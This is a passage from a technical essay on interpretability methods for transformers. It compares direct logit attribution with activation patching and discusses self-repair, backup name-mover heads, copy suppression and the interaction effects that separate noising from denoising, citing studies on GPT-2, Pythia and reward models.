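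Later work is consistent with this. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, and found that some features in these near-invisible directions change the entropy of the output, apparently through the normalisation, while others have a negligible effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on Stolfo and colleagues' finding that induction heads affect entropy neurons, and examines whether the neurons help regulate copying from the prompt.

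Logit attribution helped researchers find entropy neurons. They looked for neurons with large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits, a strange combination because training penalises large weights. A near-zero attribution is therefore suspicious if the component writes a lot. But DLA alone can't identify which component is responsible for a given S. If two neurons both write at right angles to d and only one writes enough to change S, every attribution is the same whichever neuron it is.

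Ordinary components change S too, usually by very little, but the change affects the whole logit difference. Suppose a weak head has a dot product of 0.4 out of a total of 14, and removing it lowers S from 4 to 3.95. Its attribution is 0.4/4 = 0.1, but removing it lowers the logit difference from 14/4 = 3.5 to 13.6/3.95 ≈ 3.44, a drop of only about 0.06. The smaller S makes up for part of the loss, which is a minor form of self-repair.

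*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, the paper subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputes the normalisation, and compares the change in the right token's logit with the head's DLA. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

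That's a lot, but it may overstate the problem for logit differences. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit can be far from zero for reasons that don't matter to the prediction. A change in S also rescales that irrelevant part, which cancels only when one logit is subtracted from another. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) also found the approximation good enough for its purposes. It checked its projections onto the logits by path patching the direct routes from individual neurons in the layer 10 MLP, and the results differed only in magnitude.

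Baroni and colleagues also removed the error by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing the normalisation scale with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time. This raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered set of test texts, and DLA then matched the measured effects exactly. But the converted models no longer have the mechanism that DLA missed. In the converted GPT-2 medium, ablating the three main entropy neurons had no effect. The model had also become more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Applying DLA to the converted model therefore helps somewhat in understanding the original, but it doesn't show the effects of the original's entropy neurons.

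Some newer architectures drop the plain sum that DLA relies on. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in an ordinary transformer, layer 30 can use the output of layer 3 only if that information survives all the additions in between. Attention residuals, a design from the Kimi team, instead store each layer's output separately. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer then reads a softmax-weighted average of the earlier outputs. If the final readout works the same way, DLA would have to multiply each layer's dot product by its weight. Holding these weights fixed would add an error much like the one from freezing S, because the weights depend on the outputs themselves and more weight for one layer means less for the others.

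### Comparing attribution with patching

If all three premises held, and the replacement outputs contributed nothing to the answer, DLA and noising would give the same scores. Some researchers now assume the scores will differ. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, uses attribution only to rank attention heads, then tests the selected heads by ablation and patching. It gives the reason as nonlinearity in the final normalisation and in downstream interactions.

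Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two methods on reward models, which score a language model's responses so that it can be trained to be more helpful or safer. A reward model ends in a single vector instead of an unembedding matrix, so a component's attribution is the dot product of its output with that vector. Nadaf left out the final normalisation. For patching, Nadaf took a preferred and a rejected response to the same request and replaced one component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one.

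The study covers two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, or 64 components in all. Nadaf ranked the components once by the size of their attributions and once by the size of their patching effects, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

| Preference pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
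|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from one preference pair, so each mean covers three pairs. The full study used about 695 pairs per model, but patching all 64 components took around half an hour per pair. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual numbers are only point estimates. A further complication is that ArmoRM scores responses on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each request, whereas the attributions use a plain average of the 19 directions.

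On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last three MLP layers rank highest by attribution, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. The first MLP layer (30.31), the second MLP layer (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09) rank highest by patching. The final MLP layer also has high attribution on other pairs, ranking among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category and model that Nadaf lists.

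Early layers unsurprisingly lead the patching ranking, since everything later depends on them and they can have large total effects without writing anything in the reward direction. But the top score, 30.31, is suspiciously large. It is almost five times the average reward gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses (6.4), so that patch probably did more than remove whatever made the response better.

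The late layers are more puzzling, because Nadaf reports that patching them has almost no effect. His explanation is that the residual stream is redundant and parallel paths compensate. I don't think this can be right for the last MLP layer, since only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it.

 

Replacing that layer's output at the last token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. A near-zero effect could mean that the layer contributes about the same to both, in which case its high attribution reveals little about the preference. The effect could also be an artefact, because Nadaf's procedure copies activations only over the length that the two sequences share. When the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activations, and the reward head uses only that token. McGrath and colleagues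 found the opposite pattern in their language model, where attribution and ablation agreed best in the late layers. The reward-model results therefore support the claim that the two rankings can differ, but they are weak evidence about how much or why.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report another failure of "direct logit attribution", but they use the name for a different method. They studied a transformer that takes in numerical data and outputs an equation that fits it, and looked for the components in its encoder that make it produce symbols such as "sin". The encoder doesn't write to the output directly, because a decoder sits in between. So instead of projecting anything onto the unembedding, they patched the components one at a time and ranked them by the change in the logit.

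They then started from a fully patched encoder and restored components in order of rank until the model performed well enough again. For "sin", restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the final circuit included almost every component. They also used their own method, an evolutionary search that patches many components at once and rewards small circuits. It found a working circuit of 57 components, about half of the encoder. The one-at-a-time ranking also gave larger circuits in tests with other symbols and another kind of patching.

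van Breda and Acar conclude that direct logit attribution captures mainly correlations. Their experiment doesn't support this, because both methods in the comparison intervene on the model. What it does show is that the components with the largest separate effects need not form a good circuit together. This is a problem for single-component patching at least as much as for DLA.

### The case for attribution

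Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that attribution is sometimes the better choice. They gave four language models examples of an unknown rule, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", where the question mark stands for addition, and made one example follow a different rule. That example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. The models seemed to represent both rules in their early and middle layers and to favour one only in the late layers.

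To find the heads that resolve the conflict badly, the team used DLA to measure how strongly each head favours the correct rule over the wrong one, and how far this preference drops when the bad example is present. They called the heads with the largest drops "susceptible heads" and found most of them in late layers.

They object that activation patching would flag the wrong heads. Suppose an early head brings the bad example's rule into the residual stream. Patching in its activation from the clean prompt removes the conflict, and the model answers correctly. The head gets a high score, although it played no part in resolving the conflict. They argue that DLA measures what each head contributes given the evidence it actually receives.

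Jiao and colleagues are right about what denoising would do, but their argument applies to total effects, not to patching in general. Path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver wouldn't credit the early head for its influence on later heads. Their score is very close to what that experiment would measure. It is a head's attribution on the clean prompt minus its attribution on the corrupted one, which equals the direct effect if S stays the same. They did not run any patching for comparison.

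Conversely, DLA can miss heads that do resolve the conflict. If these heads act through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, their attributions would be near zero. The susceptible heads might then play the role of the name movers, writing a result that other heads determine.

One of the team's experiments fits this possibility. They ablated a set of early and middle heads that attend heavily to particular examples and react strongly when those examples are wrong. This reduced the scores of the top susceptible heads more than ablating random heads did. So the score partly measures upstream effects, and a large drop in a late head's attribution doesn't show that the head itself handled the conflict badly.

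Jiao and colleagues say that attribution doesn't guarantee causal influence, and they checked the susceptible heads by ablation. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, ablating five of them improved performance on prompts with a bad example by 10.33%. In the three larger models, the improvement was between 0.93% and 4.34%, depending on the model and on whether they ablated five, eight or ten heads. Ablating random heads made performance worse every time. The susceptible heads therefore seem to contribute to the errors, at least in some of the models, but the ablations can't show whether they cause the bad decision or pass it on.

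## Backup heads and self-repair

Direct logit attribution can credit a head with output that later layers erase. Ablation can give a low score to a head that supplies most of the answer if later parts of the model make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the toy network, N supplied the entire logit difference of 3, but removing N reduced the difference by only 1 because B then started to write.

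### Measuring self-repair

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda define self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit when a researcher ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. If nothing later in the model responded, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be 0.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text removes almost all of that contribution, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have restored 60% of what the head contributed.

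If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components that relied on the head now do worse. The formula gives repair minus breakage, so a head with 0.3 of each would score 0.

It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of repair. In the toy network, removing N gives −1 − (−3) = 2, and removing W gives 0 − (−2) = 2. B takes over when N is removed, whereas removing W only leaves its eraser E with nothing to erase. McGrath and colleagues reduce the problem to an output y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u. If f always equals −x, f erases x and y is always 0. If f is 0 when x has its normal value and u otherwise, f is a backup for x and y is always u. Setting x to 0 doesn't change y in either case.

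Self-repair makes noising understate the main head's contribution, as it did with N, because the backup fills in. Noising gives a backup like B a score of zero, because B writes nothing while N works. Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually incomplete. Even if a backup restores 70% of an important head's contribution, the remaining 30% tends to stand out, which helps to find the main head but not the backup.

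DLA and path patching to the final residual stream both give N its full 3, but they also score B at 0 because neither lets B respond. When a researcher tests one component at a time in an otherwise intact model, none of the three methods can distinguish a backup head from a head that has nothing to do with the task.

### Knocking out a whole class of heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any heads in their circuit, since most classes of heads in it had several members doing much the same job. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages at the same time, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model.

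They then repeated their path patching search with the name movers still knocked out. Other heads now had direct effects on the output, and the team called the top eight "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes what the heads did after the knockout. Even then, the label may be inaccurate for some of them, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads resembling name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers.

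The experiment worked because the team already knew which three heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 487,344 groups of three. A researcher who had not identified the name mover class would have had little reason to try that group.

Checking that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour wouldn't have exposed the gap either. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit without the backup heads looks better by that test.

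They therefore proposed a second test, completeness. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. For example, suppose that a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and that either is enough. A circuit listing only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Remove that subcircuit from both sides, though, and the circuit is empty while the model still works.

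The smaller circuit failed this test when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit passed those versions, but a greedy search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Even with the backup heads included, the circuit evidently leaves out components that the model can use for this task.

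Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors models that still work without them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Dropout may still encourage backups in GPT-2, but models can develop them without it.

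The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. The team gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's contribution again. They added up the changes in the later layers to get the total compensation.

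In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which had lowered the top answer's logit before the ablation, now lowered it less.

When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, the later layers' response across all prompts was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect and restored about 70% of the lost logit. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The relationship did not hold for the earliest layers, which have large total effects but almost no direct effect to compensate for.

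That 92% involves less takeover by backup components than the name "Hydra effect" suggests. McGrath and colleagues also report that the balance shifts from attention to MLP layers with depth, and that at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer. The response there was mostly a reduction in that suppression.

Ablating a whole attention layer is also crude, because it removes dozens of heads with different functions. A researcher can't use the 70% figure to estimate how much repair will follow the ablation of one head.

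### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on general text instead of a narrow task. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they ablated each head on a million tokens of the model's training data by replacing the head's output with its output on another text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. They also tested several other models, including GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

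Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average the repair was incomplete for every head. The authors see this as good news for circuit-finding. A few heads usually matter much more than the others, so they should still stand out even if repair hides a large part of their measured effect. However, the amount of repair varies between heads and can push some borderline heads below a threshold.

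The amount restored also varies widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. One head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relation to how much ablating the head worsened the predictions. A fixed correction, such as dividing every ablation score by 0.3, would therefore be wrong for most individual predictions.

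Part of the repair came from MLP neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head and did so less after the ablation. On any one token, a few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In LLaMA, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons responsible varied with the text, so a researcher can't find them once and freeze the same set for every input. For a head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

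### Repair by the normalisation scale

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in heads that have no attention or MLP layer after them. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last attention heads.

The cause is the change in the normalisation scale that DLA ignores, and a few lines of algebra show how much it can restore. Let x be the final residual stream, S the normalisation scale and d the direction that raises the right token's logit. Leaving out the bias term,

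logit = (d · x) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by δ and the scale from S to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (d · x) / S′ + (d · δ) / S′

Since d · x equals S times the old logit, the first term is (S/S′) × logit. The head's change in direct effect uses the original scale, so ΔDE = (d · δ) / S and the second term is (S/S′) × ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in the paper:

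Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE as well leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

If the ablation doesn't change the scale S, this self-repair is 0. If the ablation makes S smaller, the normalisation amplifies everything that is left, including the other components' support for the right token. For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so a 2% change in the scale hides 38% of the head's direct effect.

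The scale S usually shrinks when such a head is removed. S is proportional to the length of the residual stream, and a head that strongly supports the right token tends to point in a similar direction to other components that support it. Removing the head shortens the residual stream, and a replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other texts, on 98.75% with average outputs, and on all of them with zeros. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

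The paper's summary attributes possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect, but that figure comes from measuring the normalisation's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, not as a share of all repair. The paper measures this only on the top 2% of tokens for each head. It counts any share below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. In many layers, the resulting average was around 30%, which could come from 30% repair on every token, or from full repair on 30% of tokens and none on the others. The paper treats the average as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

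In normalisation repair, the right token's logit recovers because the model divides by a smaller number. No component detects the loss or takes over the damaged component's function, which makes it harder to say that the model "compensates" for damage.

### Copy suppression

A large part of the repair in the IOI circuit works in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

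The head's weights fit this description. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the query contains only the prediction of that token. For 84.70%, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. Removing everything the head does apart from copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

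On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary". The negative heads suppress this prediction because "Mary" appears earlier in the text. Removing the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering the logit of "Mary" and the logit difference partly recovers.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair this explains by ablating the name movers and recording each later head's direct contribution before and after. A head's share of the repair is the change in its own contribution divided by the sum of all the changes. For instance, if only two heads changed, a negative head from −2 to −0.5 and a backup head from 0 to 1, their shares would be 60% and 40%. In their experiment, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair.

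When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to that name less, whereas negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more, and because they copy what they attend to, they raise its logit.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. The team took the change that the ablation makes to the name movers' output and fed it into the later heads' queries, with or without the part that points towards "Mary" in the unembedding. Leaving out that part made little difference for most backup heads. So the signal that holds them back must be mostly in other parts of the name movers' output, which projecting onto the logits would not reveal.

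Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers correct whatever errors remain in the answer represented in the residual stream. If an early head has already moved the name, later heads that could do the same job don't move it again. As evidence, they fed the residual stream that the name movers read directly to the backup heads, which then began moving names too. Backup heads also move names in ordinary text without any ablation. But their informal impression is that the model doesn't repair the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, so not all heads can work this way.

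### Measurements in larger models

Studies from 2026 have measured these kinds of repair separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated groups of "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name in IOI prompts and raise its logit. They split the result as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, H is the actual fall in the logit difference, and D − H is the self-repair for the whole group. R is the recovery from weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation.

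In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the top ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 logits came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the net response of other components, and the remainder, about 0.14, from the normalisation.

The team then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. For each model, they chose an ablation that removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution and tested it on 2,000 new prompts. They also repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads at their original outputs. The third column is calculated from the first two.

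| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with backup heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.078 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −0.125 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.354 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 |

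In the three smallest models, the ablation gave the wrong sign for the heads' effect. The heads had been contributing about 0.8 to the logit difference, but it rose slightly after the team removed them. In the three largest models, more than half of the expected drop still appeared.

Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. The suppressing heads lower the clean logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only about 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so removing the retrieval heads can reduce suppression by much more in the smaller model.

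The largest model still has backup heads, though. Holding them fixed raised the damage from 0.581 to 0.878, even though the contributions of the remaining attention heads changed by a net of only 0.07. The response was also spread over many more heads, with 34 needed to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that some of these responses cancel each other out, so there could be a lot of activity behind a small net repair.

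These results are too narrow to show that self-repair is mainly a problem of small models. They come from one task with templated prompts, and the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models in 2026. Chinchilla, with 7 billion parameters, restored about 70% in its middle layers, compared with 32% for the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The two studies used different tasks and ablated different things (whole layers in one, selected heads in the other), so model size isn't the only factor that affects how much is restored.

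Training on the task can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which self-repair for name mover 9.9 grew steadily and then shifted abruptly as a model was fine-tuned on IOI. A repair rate measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

Ahmad and colleagues asked whether compensating components switch on after damage or always respond gradually to the signal that ablation removes. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two states, with the signal and without it, and both kinds of response can produce the same results in those states.

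They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked them whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the team turned it down by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the strength it would have for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each setting, they measured how much various later components contributed to the right verdict. A backup that waits for a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. What they mostly found was a straight line,

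contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral point. Of the 81 components they tested downstream, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. For 52 of these it was negative, which means that they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

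In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, all with negative slopes. A head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily work against the answer in the intact model. For example, a head with an "own" contribution of 1.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes 0 when the signal is at full strength and 1.5 when it is neutral. The head would seem to become active only when the signal was neutral, although it followed the same rule throughout.

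The straight lines are good evidence against a sharp switch within the range tested. However, the team selected components whose weights point towards words for truth or falsehood, and other components might behave differently. They also found that the normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's study found a much larger effect, but the two results are compatible because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing it does.

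### Whether a replaceable head is a cause

Suppose a name mover head has a large direct effect, but ablating it doesn't change the model's output because backup heads fully compensate. Did the name mover cause the model to answer "Mary"?

According to Mueller, interpretability research assumes the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. In this account, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. An ablation tests the second condition, which the name mover does not meet because the effect still occurs when it is ablated.

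The condition fails whenever something else would have been enough to produce the effect. Philosophers distinguish two such situations, preemption and overdetermination. The earlier case of Suzy and Billy is preemption, because only Suzy's rock breaks the bottle. It would be overdetermination if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it.

Language models can contain both overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, two heads might each write a strong signal for a later component that needs only one of them. A name mover with a dormant backup is a case of preemption. Noising one head has no effect in either case, but denoising can distinguish them. If both heads are active, putting either one's clean output into the corrupted run restores the behaviour. A dormant backup's clean output is close to nothing, so putting it into the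 corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking of backup heads as OR gates, where either input is sufficient. This describes overdetermination well, but it doesn't distinguish an active head from a dormant backup.

Lewis accepted that something can be a cause even if the effect doesn't depend on it, as long as a chain of dependences links the two. By this standard the name mover is a cause of the final logit, which matches intuition. The logit depends on the name mover's output still being in the residual stream after the backups have read it, and that output depends on the name mover. A researcher can test the link from the output to the logit by removing the output at that point, when the backups can no longer respond, which measures the direct effect.

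But the chain rule also counts W as a cause in the toy network, even though E immediately cancels W's contribution of 2. Removing W's output after E has read it would lower the logit difference by 2. Mueller's example of the boulder and the hiker shows the same weakness in the chain rule. If B replaced N completely, N and W would both have positive direct effects and total effects of 0, and we could not tell from either number that N supplies the answer while W achieves nothing.

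One response is that the small total effect is accurate. If the model answers "Mary" just as confidently without the name mover, it doesn't need that head, however strongly the head writes towards "Mary". Anyone who wants to shrink a model, or to disable a behaviour by deleting the heads behind it, needs to know the total effect, because a high direct effect would mislead them about what deleting a head does.

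The other response is that the total effect hides the mechanism in use, since the intact model never runs without its name movers. As McGrath and colleagues note, self-repair protects a model against a kind of damage it will never meet in normal operation, so how it would cope is weak evidence of how it produced this answer. They ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that would compensate, and suggest turning to newer philosophical work on "actual causality", which deals with what caused a particular event.

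The second response is better for finding out how a model produces a behaviour. The repair rate varies across tokens, models and stages of training, so a head that is dispensable on one set of prompts may be essential on another. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, deleting the retrieval heads raised the logit difference by 0.226. That would be a good reason to prune them if IOI were the model's only task, but an explanation of how the intact model arrives at "Mary" would be wrong without them.

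## Effects that depend on other components

Activation patching changes one component at a time, but the effect can depend on what the other components are doing. Backup heads are one example. Noising misses a head if another head is already doing the same job. Denoising misses a head that works only in combination with another head if the corrupted prompt has switched that other head off.

### AND and OR

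Suppose two binary components, A and B, are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use circuits like this to explain why noising and denoising give different results.

Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. Noising A switches it off in the clean run, and denoising A switches it on in the corrupted run. If the output is A AND B, noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising A leaves it at 0 because B is still off. If the output is A OR B, noising A leaves the output at 1 because B is still on, but denoising A raises it from 0 to 1.

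| Output | Clean run | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B gets the same scores as A. Both components of the AND circuit therefore score 0 under denoising, and both components of the OR circuit score 0 under noising, just as a component that does nothing would.

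In a transformer, AND structures arise when one component depends on the output of another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the made-up example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's copy of "Nobel" doesn't recover "Prize" while the second word is still random.

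### Splitting the noising effect in two

Vaidvanathan and colleagues turn this difference into a quantity that researchers can measure for any component M. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the rest of the model gets prompt r and M's output comes from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. "The rest" means whatever reaches the later layers without passing through M, such as the existing residual stream and the other heads in M's layer. The later layers then run as normal. This gives four runs and three quantities:

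denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The paper calls the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect", because M is the only source of clean information during denoising. The noising effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

For A in the AND circuit, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which accounts for the whole noising effect. In the OR circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels a pure effect of 1. A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and a negative one means it matters less. Pearl's aspirin patient is an AND case, because the direct and indirect effects of the treatment are both zero and the recovery consists entirely of interaction.

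In the toy network, noising N lowers the logit difference by 1, while denoising N raises it by 3 because B already writes nothing in the corrupted run. The interaction is therefore −2. For B, which writes 0 on both prompts, the noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are all 0. Searching with both noising and denoising would find both components of the AND and OR circuits, but not a backup that writes nothing on either prompt.

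Kadu and colleagues use the same kind of four-run difference between two chosen sites to test whether an effect measured in one context also holds in others.

### When the two measures disagree

How large can an interaction get? Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the rest of the residual stream at the same point, and Ψ the function by which the later layers turn the residual stream into the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

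|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ between the four runs)

where curvature means the size of the second derivative.

In one dimension, let Ψ(z) = z², let the corrupted residual stream be 0, and let the clean prompt add 1 through M and 2 through the rest. The noising effect is 3² − 2² = 5 and the denoising effect is 1² − 0² = 1. The interaction is therefore 4, which is the second derivative (2) times the two changes (1 and 2). If Ψ were a straight line such as 3z, both effects would be 3. The interaction would then be 0 for changes of any size.

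The bound is only an upper limit, but it suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. To check this, the team scored every attention head with both methods and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular/plural switched | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
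| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, year changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern mostly fits, but similarity can't fully explain the correlations. The original gender bias prompts also differ by a single word, yet their correlation is only 0.603. Most heads do very little on any one task, and random reordering among them lowers a rank correlation without changing which components a researcher would pick. The low correlations are worrying mainly because important heads also change rank on IOI.

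The bound also explains why some popular test cases do not reveal this problem. Tracr is a compiler that turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance and can check whether a method finds it. It stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. The effects can interact only if such an operation also uses something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts; otherwise they add up.

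Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method that scores well on compiled models may therefore never have been tested on the interactions that trained models contain.

### Name movers and induction heads

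The team then examined the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. The table gives the ranks of some heads among all 144, where rank 1 is the head that helps the right answer most.

| Head | Class | Denoising (pure) | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
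| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
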